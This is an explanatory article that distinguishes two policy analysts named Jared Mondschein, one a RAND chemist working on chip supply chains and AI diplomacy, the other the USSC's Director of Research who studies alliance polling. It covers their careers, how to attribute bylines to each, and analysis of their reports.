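# Jared Mondschein of RAND and Jared Mondschein of the United States Studies Centre: two people, two careers

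## Two analysts with the same name

Two policy analysts are named Jared Mondschein. The RAND Mondschein is a chemist who works as a physical scientist at RAND, a US nonprofit research institution that does much of its work for the US government, including the armed forces. He has also worked at the US State Department on AI diplomacy, which covers a government's dealings with other countries over the development, trade and rules of artificial intelligence. The USSC Mondschein is Director of Research at the United States Studies Centre (USSC), a research centre at the University of Sydney that studies the United States and its alliance with Australia. Their official biographies have no degree or employer in common.

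### RAND and the United States Studies Centre

RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND, with backing from the US Army Air Forces, and became an independent nonprofit two years later. The name is a contraction of "research and development". RAND later dropped "Corporation" from its name because people had come to associate the word with for-profit companies. The chemist's affiliation lines use both "RAND" and "RAND Corporation" for the same employer. RAND runs four federally funded research and development centres, which are independent bodies that do research for the US government and advise its leaders, and a graduate school, the RAND School of Public Policy. It has four offices in the United States, three in Europe and one in Australia.

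RAND's *How We're Funded*, dated October 2026, reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year, net of subcontracts and RAND-initiated research. Federal agencies supplied about $334 million of that, or 71 per cent. The Air Force, the Army, and the Office of the Secretary of War (formerly of Defense) with other national security agencies together paid about $185 million. Contributions and foundation money came to another $91 million, and private companies paid $2.9 million. RAND mostly studies what clients and grantmakers request, but says it bases its conclusions on evidence alone.

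Some of this research is classified, but most is not, and RAND publishes it free online as research reports, shorter papers and reprints of its staff's newspaper commentary. *Securing the Microelectronics Supply Chain* (Mondschein, Welburn and Gonzales, 2022) sets out four questions about the US military's access to chips. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the work, and a Pentagon office reviewed the text for security before RAND could release it.

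The USSC is much younger than RAND and is part of a university. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Mission and history*, Australian prime minister John Howard announced an endowment of 25 million Australian dollars for the centre in 2006. It opened at the University of Sydney in 2007 and admitted its first students a year later. It offers an undergraduate major in American Studies and postgraduate subjects in US Studies. Its research programs cover US politics and society, foreign policy and defence, economic security and, since 2022, technology. Its staff publish reports, opinion surveys, books and journal articles, and comment on American affairs for Australian and international media.

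The United States Studies Centre gets its money from tuition, investment income, governments, companies, foundations and private donors. Its *Sources of funding* lists current funders that include the Australian Government, the US State Department, the South Korean embassy, the Japan Foundation, Microsoft, and the Australian arms of the defence contractors Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Thales. The centre claims sole editorial control over its content, and its policy is that publications reflect only their authors' views.

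RAND and the United States Studies Centre share some funders. The State Department is on both institutions' lists, and RAND's entry includes the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, one of the two offices where the RAND Mondschein served. Both also receive Australian public money, as RAND counts the Australian Department of Defence among its clients. A connection with the State Department or the Australian government therefore doesn't show which Mondschein a text is about.

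### The two biographies

RAND (as of late July 2026) and the United States Studies Centre (USSC) each publish a short biography of their own analyst, titled *Jared Mondschein*. The University of Sydney's *Jared Mondschein* is an older biography of the USSC analyst, from when he was still a research associate at the centre.

| | The RAND Mondschein | The USSC Mondschein |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | B.S. in chemistry, Union College; Ph.D. in chemistry, Penn State University | B.A. in government and international affairs, Skidmore College; M.A. in international relations, King's College London |
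| Earlier posts | Detail to the US State Department (Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology; Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy); no earlier employer listed | Research analyst, Bloomberg BNA; research associate, Council on Foreign Relations; editorial assistant, *Foreign Policy* magazine; assistant editor, a policy journal in Beijing |
| Present post | Physical scientist, RAND; professor of policy analysis, RAND School of Public Policy | Director of Research, USSC |
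| Stated research field | Emerging technologies and foreign policy | None in the current biography; US–Australian economic relations in the older one |
| Outlets named | *New York Times*, *Los Angeles Times*, *The Hill*, *Route Fifty* | ABC, BBC, CNN, *Foreign Policy*, MSNBC, Sky News, major Australian mastheads |

"Physical scientist" is a RAND job title for researchers who trained in a science such as chemistry or physics and now do policy analysis. A detail is a temporary posting to a government office in which the person keeps their original job, so RAND's Mondschein remained a RAND employee while he worked at the State Department.

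The two careers come closest in foreign policy. The RAND Mondschein, a chemist, studies where foreign policy meets new technology. The USSC Mondschein, who is based in Sydney, took a degree in international relations and once worked for *Foreign Policy* magazine. Only the RAND analyst's biography mentions chemistry, and only the USSC analyst's mentions Australia.

RAND does not appear in either the current or the older Sydney biography. The older one is a useful check because an institution can trim a biography as a person becomes more senior. Both versions list the same two universities and the same four earlier employers, and in both his job immediately before the centre is at Bloomberg BNA, where he worked on cross-border tax.

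### Why they cannot be one person

The different degrees alone do not prove that these are two men, since a chemist can go on to take a master's degree in international relations. But if they were one man, each biography would omit half of his education, and the United States Studies Centre would be omitting a doctorate. That would be odd, because the centre is careful about titles. As of June 2026, its *Resident experts* list includes the chief executive, "Dr Michael J. Green", and a lecturer, "Dr Kathryn Robison", but gives Jared Mondschein, the Director of Research, no such title.

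The 2022 dates are stronger evidence. On 28 February, RAND published the microelectronics paper by Mondschein and colleagues. A note at the end identifies Mondschein as a RAND physical scientist with a Ph.D. in chemistry. On 11 October, *The Hill*, a US political newspaper, ran the article that RAND republished the next day as *The CHIPS Act Alone Won't Secure U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2022). Its author was again a RAND physical scientist.

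On 26 October, fifteen days after the article in *The Hill*, the USSC released a report by its Director of Research and a colleague, Victoria Cooper. *US midterms 2022* (Mondschein and Cooper 2022) draws on a YouGov survey, run between 5 and 9 September, of a little over a thousand people in each of Australia, the United States and Japan. In the foreword, Green credits the two with designing the survey alongside other USSC scholars, so the USSC Mondschein was already working for the centre a month before the RAND Mondschein's article came out.

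The RAND and USSC jobs overlapped, so this was not one person moving from one institution to the other, in either direction. In late July 2026, almost four years after that October, RAND still listed its Mondschein as a physical scientist. That same month, the USSC still listed its Mondschein as Director of Research in an author list for Green, Mondschein and colleagues.

Neither institution's listing indicates that one man held both posts at once, though researchers do take second affiliations and the United States Studies Centre (USSC) has many non-resident fellows. The USSC lists Mondschein among its resident experts, not its non-resident fellows. Joint appointments are marked in the resident list, where the entries for Brendon O'Connor and David Smith each name the other part of the University of Sydney that shares the post. Mondschein's entry gives only his directorship. RAND's biography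 includes a professorship and a past government posting, but no post in Sydney.

### Assigning a byline or a quotation

A reader can start with the affiliation line, which gives the author's or speaker's job and employer. It usually appears at the end of an opinion article or beside the first quotation in a news story. "Physical scientist", "RAND", "RAND Corporation" or a doctorate in chemistry means the chemist. "Director of Research", "United States Studies Centre", "USSC" or "University of Sydney" means the other man, as does "research associate" at the centre in older pieces.

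Without an affiliation line, a reader has to judge by subject, which is unreliable because the two men's fields overlap. Chip supply chains and AI diplomacy suggest the RAND Mondschein. US elections, the US alliance with Australia and AUKUS (the 2021 security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) suggest the USSC Mondschein. But the USSC Mondschein's survey with Cooper included questions about working with allies on artificial intelligence, quantum computers and semiconductor manufacturing, so a search for the surname together with "semiconductors" can bring up either man.

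Their fields also overlap on minerals. At the State Department, the RAND Mondschein worked on supply chains for permanent magnets, many of which contain rare earths, and the economic security program at the United States Studies Centre studies critical minerals. A quotation about rare earths that gives no affiliation could plausibly come from either man.

The outlet is even weaker evidence. No outlet appears on both men's lists. The RAND Mondschein's list is mostly American newspapers, and the USSC Mondschein's is mostly broadcasters and the Australian press. But neither list is complete, and the USSC Mondschein's includes the American broadcasters CNN and MSNBC. An outlet can support an attribution that has other evidence, but it should not be the only evidence for one.

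Two texts illustrate the method. The first, an October 2022 article on the CHIPS Act, the US law that funds domestic chip manufacturing, argues that new factories alone will not make the supply of chips secure. RAND's copy ends by identifying the author as "a physical scientist at the nonprofit, nonpartisan RAND Corporation". *The Hill*'s own copy has the same line, so RAND did not add it when reprinting. The subject also matches that of the February 2022 microelectronics paper, and RAND's biography lists *The Hill* among its outlets. All three clues point to the RAND Mondschein.

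The second text is a remark to the Australian Associated Press, a news agency, before the 2024 US presidential election. Mondschein said he did not see AUKUS as at risk under either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The United States Studies Centre's *US election unpredictable but Australia pact a sure bet* identifies him as "USSC Director of Research Jared Mondschein", so he is the Centre's Mondschein, not RAND's. He had the same title when he made a similar point to the Australian news site *Crikey* that year, in the Centre's *Rudd works room at Republican convention to shore up Trumpified AUKUS deal*. The biography mentions the Australian press only in general terms, which is consistent with both outlets.

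Without the job titles, the AUKUS remark would be harder to attribute than the CHIPS Act article. The article could still be attributed to the RAND Mondschein with little doubt, because its proposals for tracing suppliers and catching counterfeit parts closely follow his research. The AUKUS remark is less clear because AUKUS covers advanced technologies as well as nuclear-powered submarines, RAND has an office in Australia, and the RAND Mondschein works on technology and foreign policy. The election angle and the Australian news agency would favour the USSC Mondschein without proving that he was the speaker.

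Some author pages don't show which Mondschein wrote the articles. Open Forum, an Australian website, lists pieces from November 2020 to September 2025 under the name alone. Those on Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Jimmy Carter and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk fit the USSC Mondschein well. One from 12 February 2022 is harder to attribute. It concerns the commercialisation of university research, which the RAND Mondschein, a chemist, might also write about, and it appeared sixteen days before the RAND paper on microelectronics. But it discusses an Australian federal government plan, so the USSC Mondschein is much more likely to be the author. A copy of the article with an affiliation line would show which of them wrote it.

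## The RAND scientist: from chemistry to chips and AI diplomacy

### Splitting water in strong acid

The earliest publication that appears to be the RAND Mondschein's is a chemistry paper. Mondschein, Callejas and colleagues described a film that helps an electric current split water into hydrogen and oxygen, even in strong acid, in *Crystalline Cobalt Oxide Films for Sustained Electrocatalytic Oxygen Evolution*, published in *Chemistry of Materials* on 14 February 2017. The paper's first author is Jared S. Mondschein and its last is Raymond Schaak, whom Penn State lists as a professor of materials chemistry. The RAND Mondschein earned his doctorate at Penn State and is very likely the same person, but the match rests on name, university and field, and confirming it would take a thesis record.

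Splitting water produces hydrogen at one electrode and oxygen at the other. Oxygen is the harder half, because two molecules of water have to give up four electrons and four hydrogen ions to make a single molecule of it:

2 H₂O → O₂ + 4 H⁺ + 4 e⁻

Splitting water takes 1.23 volts in theory but more in practice, and chemists call the extra voltage the overpotential. A good catalyst on the oxygen electrode keeps the overpotential low, which saves electricity.

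In acid, the catalyst also must not dissolve, and few materials are both active and durable. Huynh, Ozel and colleagues, who worked on the same problem, noted that cobalt and nickel oxides make oxygen well but dissolve in acid, while manganese oxides are stable but make oxygen poorly. Oxides of precious metals such as iridium are both active and durable, so chemists had relied on them almost exclusively. But iridium is rare and expensive, which makes it hard to produce hydrogen cheaply on a large scale.

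Huynh and colleagues combined cobalt and manganese in one film, so that the cobalt acted as the catalyst and the manganese held the structure together. Mondschein and colleagues used cobalt oxide without the manganese. They deposited cobalt onto conductive fluorine-doped tin oxide and heated it in air at 400 °C. The cobalt reacted with oxygen to form crystalline Co₃O₄, which bonded strongly, both mechanically and electrically, to the layer beneath. They ran the electrodes in 0.5 molar sulphuric acid, which has a pH of about 0.3 and is more than a hundred times as acidic as the pH 2.5 solution in which Huynh and colleagues tested their films.

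The cobalt oxide film carried 10 milliamps per square centimetre for over 12 hours, at an overpotential of 570 millivolts. Nearly all of the current went into making oxygen rather than into side reactions such as corrosion. At that rate each square centimetre gives off roughly 27 millilitres of oxygen in 12 hours. At lower currents the films kept working for days or weeks.

The 570 millivolts, which Mondschein and colleagues call moderate, adds almost 50% to the theoretical voltage and raises the electricity bill. Twelve hours is also very short compared with the years an industrial electrolyser has to run. The experiment showed that a common metal oxide could make oxygen in strong acid at a useful rate, but it did not produce a replacement for iridium.

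### From the laboratory to the Pentagon's suppliers

Mondschein had moved into policy research by 2021, though RAND gives no date for his arrival. He was eighth of eleven authors on *Managing Risk in Globalized Supply Chains* (O'Connell, Roer et al., 2021), a report on supply chains for the US Air Force. Among other things, the report recommended a permanent training curriculum in supply chain risk management for the Pentagon officials who buy equipment. Supply chain risk management means finding the weak points among one's suppliers and their suppliers, and planning for what happens if one fails.

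*Securing the Microelectronics Supply Chain*, published in February 2022, applied this approach to chips. Mondschein wrote it with Jonathan Welburn, who studies how failures spread through an economy, and Daniel Gonzales, a physicist by training who works on military communications and cybersecurity. They finished it in December 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. They wrote that the US share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity had fallen from about 38 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2020, and that forecasters expected it to drop below 10 per cent by 2030.

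Mondschein and colleagues blame both the economics of the industry and foreign subsidies. A new chip plant could cost up to $20 billion, and a company that brought its chips to market late might never recover the money, so US investors held back. US analysts estimated that Chinese incentives covered up to 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of a plant, and those of Taiwan and South Korea about 25 to 30 per cent. American states and cities typically offered 10 to 15 per cent, and the federal government offered no direct incentive. These figures date from before Congress funded the CHIPS Act in 2022.

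Against this background the paper poses four questions:

1. Why does the United States need supply chain risk management, and when does it need more factories of its own?
2. Does the Pentagon need the newest chips, or can it accept chips several generations old from suppliers it trusts?
3. How can the Pentagon coordinate its efforts to reduce the risk?
4. Which mix of policies would build a chip industry that serves US strategic goals?

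### Floods, hackers and hostile governments

The question about risk management arises because so few companies make the world's chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC alone had 71 per cent of the foundry market, the business of making chips that other companies design. Mondschein, Welburn and Gonzales think production at home or in allied countries could help if a political crisis cut off supply. They expect better planning and information sharing to help more with natural disasters and cyberattacks.

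Two of their examples involve hard drives rather than chips. In 2011, floods in Thailand, which made 40 per cent of the world's hard drives, caused a global shortage. A year later, hackers wiped tens of thousands of drives at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which caused another shortage when it rushed to buy 50,000 new ones. The hackers had not touched a hard-drive factory, so a manufacturer watching only its own suppliers would have had no warning of the shortage.

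Tampering is harder to document. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had compromised circuit boards made by the company Supermicro, some of which reached Apple and the Pentagon. Both disputed the story. Mondschein and colleagues report the denials and use the episode only to illustrate what could be hidden in hardware.

Their main practical suggestion is to collect data on which companies supply which others, so that analysts could find the firms whose failure would do the most damage before anything goes wrong. They think such measures might be more feasible than a large effort to reverse trade patterns and withdraw from global chip supply chains. They don't estimate how much risk the measures would remove, or at what cost.

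### Which chips the Pentagon needs

The armed forces keep equipment in service far longer than consumers keep phones, so they need spare parts for old systems as well as powerful chips for new ones. Engineers sort chips by "node size", in nanometres (nm). Node size once referred to a physical dimension on the chip but now mostly labels a manufacturing generation, and newer generations have smaller numbers. The paper divides the Pentagon's needs as follows.

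| Type of chip | Node size | Examples of use | Sources in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | Under 14 nm | Artificial intelligence and other heavy computing | Below 10 nm, only TSMC and Samsung |
| State of the practice | 14 to 100 nm | Communications at particular radio frequencies | US suppliers certified by the Pentagon |
| Legacy | Over 100 nm | Radiation-resistant chips for space; lasers for sensors | Certified US suppliers; a Pentagon plant for obsolete parts |

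The Pentagon used to get advanced chips through its Trusted Foundry program, first from IBM and then from GlobalFoundries, which bought IBM's chip-making business. But GlobalFoundries chose not to develop chip technology below 12 nm, and Intel, the other large US manufacturer of advanced chips, had not succeeded in making chips below 10 nm. That left the US military increasingly dependent on plants in East Asia for the chips that AI requires.

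Mondschein and colleagues conclude that the Pentagon needs both old and new chips. They call access to state-of-the-art chips "critical" to keeping the US military lead through AI and other technologies that need a lot of computing power. They also warn the Pentagon not to neglect the older chips that its existing systems run on. The Pentagon could not simply tell manufacturers to meet these needs, because it accounted for less than 1 per cent of world demand for semiconductors.

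### Who is in charge, and of what plan

Within the Pentagon, responsibility for the problem was split among the chief information officer, two under secretaries, the heads of the department's components and the secretaries of the armed services. Separate policies covered buying, counterfeit parts, trusted networks and cybersecurity, and some were too vague to enforce. Mondschein and colleagues found this fragmentation to be a key barrier to progress. An official buying parts might not know that the department had laboratories that could test them.

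They proposed a coordinating body. One candidate was the Joint Federated Assurance Center, which already tested hardware and software for weaknesses. The body could choose offices to lead training and information management, and could work with industry. The training would cover what buyers should ask of suppliers, where to have parts tested and where to find obsolete ones, in line with the curriculum O'Connell and colleagues had recommended a year earlier.

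The paper sorts the available policies into those that promote the US industry, such as research grants and factory subsidies, and those that protect it, such as reviews of foreign investment, prosecutions for the theft of trade secrets, and export controls like the restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei. Among the protective policies, the Justice Department's efforts to secure American research might cut US scientists off from foreign talent, and other rules might make weapons more expensive. Promotion may also fail to help the US industry if foreign companies are the first to turn ideas from US-funded research into products.

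The larger difficulty was that the government had not yet published a microelectronics strategy. Without one, nobody could say which parts of the industry the country had to keep at home, or measure whether a subsidy had worked. Mondschein and his co-authors do not choose a mix of policies, but they doubt that US incentives designed in 2021 would be enough if Europe and Asia kept offering more.

### New factories or better information

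By October 2022 Congress had funded the CHIPS Act, and Mondschein had a more definite position. In *The CHIPS Act Alone Won't Secure U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chains*, an article for *The Hill*, he accepts that the law could revive American chip manufacturing. He cites a projection that it would add capacity for more than a million wafers a month (a wafer is a thin silicon disc on which a plant makes many chips at once). But the government first had to hire staff and invite proposals, and companies had to train workers and build the plants. Until then the country would still depend on foreign suppliers.

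Some of that dependence might never end, because chip supply chains cross so many borders that replacing every foreign supplier could be impossible. New factories also do little to supply obsolete parts, which nobody can make at a profit any more. The United States would probably keep buying these from foreign distributors. Many of these distributors lack the manufacturer's authorisation, and some of the parts they sell are counterfeit.

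Counterfeit chips are often real chips with false markings. *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain*, from the Pentagon-sponsored information centre DSIAC, describes "blacktopped" parts, on which the counterfeiter has covered the original surface and stamped a new identification code. Sometimes the chip inside cannot do the job its markings indicate. Genuine manufacturers also occasionally re-mark their own parts, so altered markings do not prove fraud.

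Mondschein's main figure comes from a 2012 report by the Senate Armed Services Committee, which found nearly 1,800 cases of counterfeit electronics in defence equipment, from thermal weapon sights to military aircraft. The committee had also held a public hearing on the subject (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 112-340*), where the chair explained the stakes by noting that pilots rely on night-vision systems that depend on transistors the size of paper clips, and that troops rely on radios and GPS devices to stay in contact with their units.

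The number is good evidence that counterfeits reached weapons, but weaker evidence of how common they were in 2022. It was ten years old by then, and it counts the cases that investigators found, without a total number of parts for comparison. Mondschein acknowledges in RAND's copy of the article that the Pentagon had since introduced new ways of dealing with the problem, but he complains that they did not work on a large enough scale. Officials usually had to send a suspect chip to a laboratory for detailed analysis, and they still knew little about their suppliers' suppliers.

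He therefore wants the government to fund research on tools as well as factories. Some tools would collect and analyse supply-chain data to find risks shared by many buyers. Others would help agencies and companies share what they know, or detect malicious chips early. All of them would have to handle the full volume of chip imports, and customs officers could use them at the border. Mondschein admits that companies may not want to hand over data about their suppliers, and getting that data could be the hardest part of the plan.

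There is a good case for putting factories first, and much of the evidence for it comes from Mondschein's own work. If a war or blockade closed Taiwan's chip plants, the United States could use a perfect map of suppliers to identify exactly which chips it had lost, but not to replace them. Stockpiles would help for a while, but new plants take years to build, so construction would have to start before the crisis. Plants elsewhere would also be useful after an earthquake or a drought in Taiwan, which weakens the February paper's suggestion that natural disasters are mainly a matter for risk management.

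Mondschein concedes part of this in the article, accepting that domestic production may reduce the danger from tensions between China and Taiwan and that the emphasis on manufacturing may be right for the long term. But he argues that risk management tools, "not just new fabs", could resolve many more supply-chain problems. That may be true of the number of problems, but losing Taiwan's output, though a rarer event, would do far more harm than a great many counterfeit parts. Still, research on tracing and testing chips would presumably cost much less than a $20 billion plant, so the government could pay for both. The claim in his title, that the CHIPS Act *alone* is not enough, therefore still holds.

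### At the State Department

Mondschein later worked on technology diplomacy while on detail to the State Department, in the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy and the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology. RAND does not date the detail. The department opened the bureau in April 2022 to handle cybersecurity, internet policy and related questions in its dealings with other countries. It set up the special envoy's office in January 2023 to coordinate diplomacy on fields such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, so he cannot have started there earlier. By July 2026, his biography described the whole detail as past.

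RAND, his employer, says he "led the development and implementation of U.S. foreign policy" on AI diplomacy, permanent magnet supply chains and strategic capital flows, but does not name any agreement, negotiation or policy. This is evidence that he had a leading role in these areas, but not that he was responsible for any particular decision.

Permanent magnets raise much the same problem as chips. According to the International Energy Agency, rare earth magnets are used in electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors, AI data centres and weapons. Demand for the four main magnet elements (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium) has doubled since 2015, and the agency expects it to grow by another third by 2030. Supply remains among the most geographically concentrated of all critical minerals.

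China showed the risk of that concentration on 4 April 2025, when it announced export restrictions on heavy rare earths and permanent magnets. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes that year's Chinese measures to US tariffs and semiconductor controls. It judges the response by sustained output, diverse supply and private investment, and gives less weight to policy announcements. This is close to the factories-first argument about chips. It is unknown whether Mondschein was still at the State Department when the restrictions began.

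"Strategic capital flows" generally refers to cross-border investment that affects national security, such as a foreign company's purchase of a chip maker. In 2022, Mondschein and colleagues listed the US government's reviews of foreign investment among the policies that protect American technology.

AI diplomacy has changed with the administration. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for exporting American AI technology to partner countries, countering Chinese influence in international bodies, tightening export controls and coordinating on national security risks. In practice the administration has concentrated on exporting the technology. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios presented an export program that includes a role for leading AI companies from partner countries.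 Nothing on the public record connects Mondschein to these policies.

Mondschein has no known signed statement on AI risk. The closest he has come to a view on military AI is the 2022 argument that the Pentagon needs access to the most advanced chips. That argument presupposes that the United States should seek a military advantage through AI, and concerns the hardware this would require. It does not address how far commanders should trust such systems or which decisions a human should make.

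## The Sydney research director: from Washington to the US–Australia alliance

### Beijing, Washington, Sydney

The USSC Mondschein worked in magazine editing and tax before moving into alliance policy. His USSC biography doesn't date his early jobs, but if it lists them in reverse order, as such biographies usually do, he began as an assistant editor at a policy journal in Beijing. He then became an editorial assistant at *Foreign Policy* magazine, and later worked on Asia at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. His last job before Sydney was the tax job, in Washington with the legal and tax publisher Bloomberg BNA. Bloomberg bought BNA in 2011, so he cannot have worked there under that name before then.

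His first known post at the USSC was research associate. His older Sydney biography gives his field as US–Australian economic relations. By 8 January 2021 he was a senior research fellow. That is his title in the United States Studies Centre's *More US violence inevitable* (2021), a notice of his comments to the *Daily Telegraph* two days after the attack on the US Capitol. He still held that post in May 2021 and had become Director of Research by October 2022.

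His reports from these years deal less with trade than with American politics and its consequences for Australia. The Analysis & Policy Observatory, an online library of policy research, lists him as an author of *Red book, Blue book*, a guide to the next US administration that is half about a Biden presidency and half about a second Trump term. Two reports on the state of the United States followed, one in 2021, the seventieth anniversary of the ANZUS treaty that underlies the alliance, and one about a year later on Biden's agenda. He and the political scientist Simon Jackman also wrote a chapter on attitudes to alliances and AUKUS, in a volume they wrote with colleagues.

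### Turning Australian research into business

He also kept up an interest in economics. In *Our unis are far behind the world's best at commercialising research* (The Conversation, 2021), Mondschein and two business academics, Rajat Roy and Vik Naidoo, argued that Australian universities do excellent research but rarely turn it into products. Public research bodies in countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom produced at least twice as many inventions and start-ups per billion dollars spent as Australia's did.

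The three recommended that governments attract venture capital and large companies that do a lot of their own research. They cited Israel's Yozma program, in which the government supplied 40 per cent of the money that private investors raised from 1993 to 1998. They also wanted Australia to have more industry PhDs, which France and Denmark already support, and a single national office to help universities bring inventions to market, because some universities' own offices do little.

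Nine months later, Scott Morrison's government announced a ten-year plan worth 2.2 billion Australian dollars. The Open Forum article with no affiliation line is about this plan, and the USSC Mondschein almost certainly wrote it. The United States Studies Centre hosts the text of The Conversation's *Will the government's $2.2bn, 10-year plan get a better return* (2022), which covers the same plan and continues the argument of the 2021 article. Public Accountant, which reprinted the 2021 article, identifies Mondschein as a senior research fellow at the centre. Bond University, where Roy worked, lists the 2022 article among its research, so Roy was probably a co-author again.

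Most of the money, 1.6 billion dollars, was to help university projects get from early research to a product that someone will buy. But the article puts more emphasis on the 296 million dollars for 1,800 PhDs and 800 fellowships with links to industry. Global rankings reward universities for publishing, and a high ranking attracts students, so universities press their staff to publish and researchers have little reason to make anything useful. PhD students who work with companies could weaken this focus on publishing. But the article says this depends on the researchers, some of whom don't want to become entrepreneurs.

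This explanation leaves out the companies. In *Positive measures and missed opportunities in University Research Commercialisation action plan*, the Australian Academy of Science objected that the plan gave universities and researchers incentives to work with industry but gave industry no incentive to work with them. Mondschein, Roy and Naidoo had made a similar point in 2021, when they wrote that Australian industry spends less on research than industry in most of the developed world. The Academy's objection is strong because an industry PhD needs a company that wants the student, and the 2022 article would have been better if it had repeated the 2021 point.

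Burt (2022) was more hopeful in *Incentivising researchers is key to better science commercialisation outcomes*, welcoming the plan as an acknowledgement that entrepreneurial researchers matter most. But the problem continued after the Morrison government. According to Times Higher Education's *Is Australia's latest research review a threat to university autonomy?*, a later review led by Robyn Denholm, the chair of Tesla, was moving towards conclusions with a familiar commercial focus.

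### Asking three countries about the alliance

By late 2022 Mondschein's main work was opinion polling. For the midterms report, Mondschein and Cooper surveyed 1,068 Australians, 1,066 Americans and 1,015 Japanese. The most striking change was in the United States, where 58 per cent said the alliance with Australia made their country more secure, up from 44 per cent nine months earlier. Among Australians, 63 per cent said the same of their alliance with the United States. Yet 70 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat important to make allies pay more for US security assistance.

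Midterm campaigns are rarely about foreign policy, but nearly three-quarters of Australians and Japanese thought the 2022 US midterms mattered to their own countries. In the United States Studies Centre's *US trust in Australia jumps 14% in less than a year* (2022), Mondschein pointed out that Congress controls the money for defence and foreign policy. Australians were more worried about the next presidential election. Half thought a second Trump term would be bad for Australia, while 19 per cent thought the same of a second Biden term.

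The United States Studies Centre's *One year from the 2024 US presidential election* (2023), which Mondschein and Cooper wrote with Samuel Garrett and Ava Kalinauskas, repeated many of the questions. YouGov surveyed 1,019 Australians, 1,055 Americans and 1,015 Japanese between 15 and 25 August 2023. The share of Australians who thought war with China likely had fallen from 58 to 49 per cent. In the Centre's *Australians think war with China is less likely than in previous years*, Mondschein called this one of the most surprising results. Confidence in the US alliance had also fallen, and the report suggests that a surge after Russia's invasion of Ukraine was wearing off. If Trump won, 37 per cent of Australians would want to leave the alliance and 44 per cent would not.

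Both surveys covered technology. On the 2022 question about developing AI, quantum computers and chips with allies, 72 per cent of Americans favoured working with Australia and 61 per cent with Japan, and no more than 6 per cent of people in any of the three countries had reservations. The report puts support at 70 per cent or more in all three countries, which is slightly too high. The United States Studies Centre's *Collaboration on emerging technologies* gives 69 per cent of Australians and 64 per cent of Japanese in favour of working with the United States. The question also grouped the three technologies, so respondents who wanted joint chip factories but distrusted AI could not say so.

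In 2023, between 75 and 85 per cent of people in each country wanted their government to join its allies in restricting Chinese access to sensitive technology.

### How much the polls can show

The centre repeated several of these questions in its *Allies and partners poll 2024*, *Allies and partners poll 2025* and *Allies and partners poll 2026*. Mondschein wrote the 2024 and 2025 reports with Garrett and Kalinauskas, but it is unclear whether he worked on the 2026 one. Australian respondents answered as follows.

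| Dates of the survey | Australian sample | US alliance makes Australia more secure | Nuclear-powered submarines are a good idea for Australia | AI regulation should come before innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 September 2022 | 1,068 | 63% | About half | No figure |
| 15–25 August 2023 | 1,019 | 54% | 49% | No figure |
| 17–25 June 2024 | 1,013 | 55% | 51% | 67% |
| 7–20 August 2025 | 1,070 | 42% | 51% | 67% |
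| 13–22 May 2026 | 1,045 | 42% | 48% | 68% |

In a sample of about a thousand people, chance alone can move a result by about 3 percentage points either way, and the difference between two polls by a little over 4. The falls in confidence in 2023 and 2025 are much larger than that, so they almost certainly reflect a change in Australian opinion. The one-point rise in 2024 could easily be due to chance. These margins don't account for the possibility that people who take online surveys think differently from people who don't.

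Confidence in the alliance is also different from wanting to keep it. In 2025 only 42 per cent of Australians said it made them more secure, but just 17 per cent wanted to withdraw, and 47 per cent thought Australia needed the United States more than ever. Many Australians seem to think the United States has become a less reliable protector but see no better one. Asking only about security would not have shown this, so long surveys like these are useful.

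Polls are weaker evidence of what people would give up for the alliance. In 2022, 70 per cent of Americans and Australians said they would pay at least $500 more for a phone made outside China. Each person was randomly shown one of four price differences, so if the groups were equal, each had only about 270 people and a margin of error of 6 points. More importantly, nobody had to buy the phone. Discussing the question with the broadcaster SBS, in the United States Studies Centre's *Australian public supports an assertive attitude towards China*, Mondschein describes people as willing to pay more "at least rhetorically". In 2023 only 36 per cent of Australians and 37 per cent of Americans accepted new taxes to help their armed forces compete with China's.

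Support for a policy also falls when the question mentions a downside. In 2023, 84 per cent of Australians wanted to hold China to account on human rights. A year later the centre added to the question that this might hurt Australian businesses, and support fell to 69 per cent. Some of that fall may reflect a change in opinion over the year, but a separate Australian poll found a similar effect within one survey. According to The Australia Today's *Australians are markedly more worried about the US, still wary about China*, 72 per cent backed higher defence spending, but 55 per cent did when the question mentioned trade-offs such as health or education.

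Comparisons between countries also need care, because the 2022 survey worded its Taiwan question differently for Americans. Australians and Japanese had the option of sending forces "to help the United States", while Americans had the option of sending their own. Nearly half of Australians and about a third of Americans agreed with the version they were given.

### Was AUKUS safe from the election?

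In July 2024 Mondschein expected AUKUS to survive whoever won the US presidency. According to the United States Studies Centre's account of his *Crikey* interview, his reason was that the governments involved had "already sort of 'Trumpified' this agreement". Its terms favour the United States, so any president has a reason to keep it.

The argument has the advantage of not relying on Trump's affection for allies. A president who sees alliances as business deals might well like the submarine plan, because Australia expects to spend up to 368 billion Australian dollars on it over thirty years, including on Virginia-class boats bought from the United States.

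But the US Navy also wants those boats. American law requires the president to certify before any transfer that it will not weaken the US submarine force, and a president who puts American advantage first might refuse. In 2022, Mondschein and Cooper had written of possible gaps in the three partners' capacity to produce defence equipment. If the shipyards fall behind, a president could stop the delivery out of the same self-interest that protects the agreement.

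Most Australians did not share Mondschein's confidence. In the centre's June 2024 poll, 36 per cent expected Trump to cancel AUKUS if he won, 18 per cent did not and 46 per cent were unsure. These results show how anxious Australians were, but few of them can have known much about the Washington politics of submarine building.

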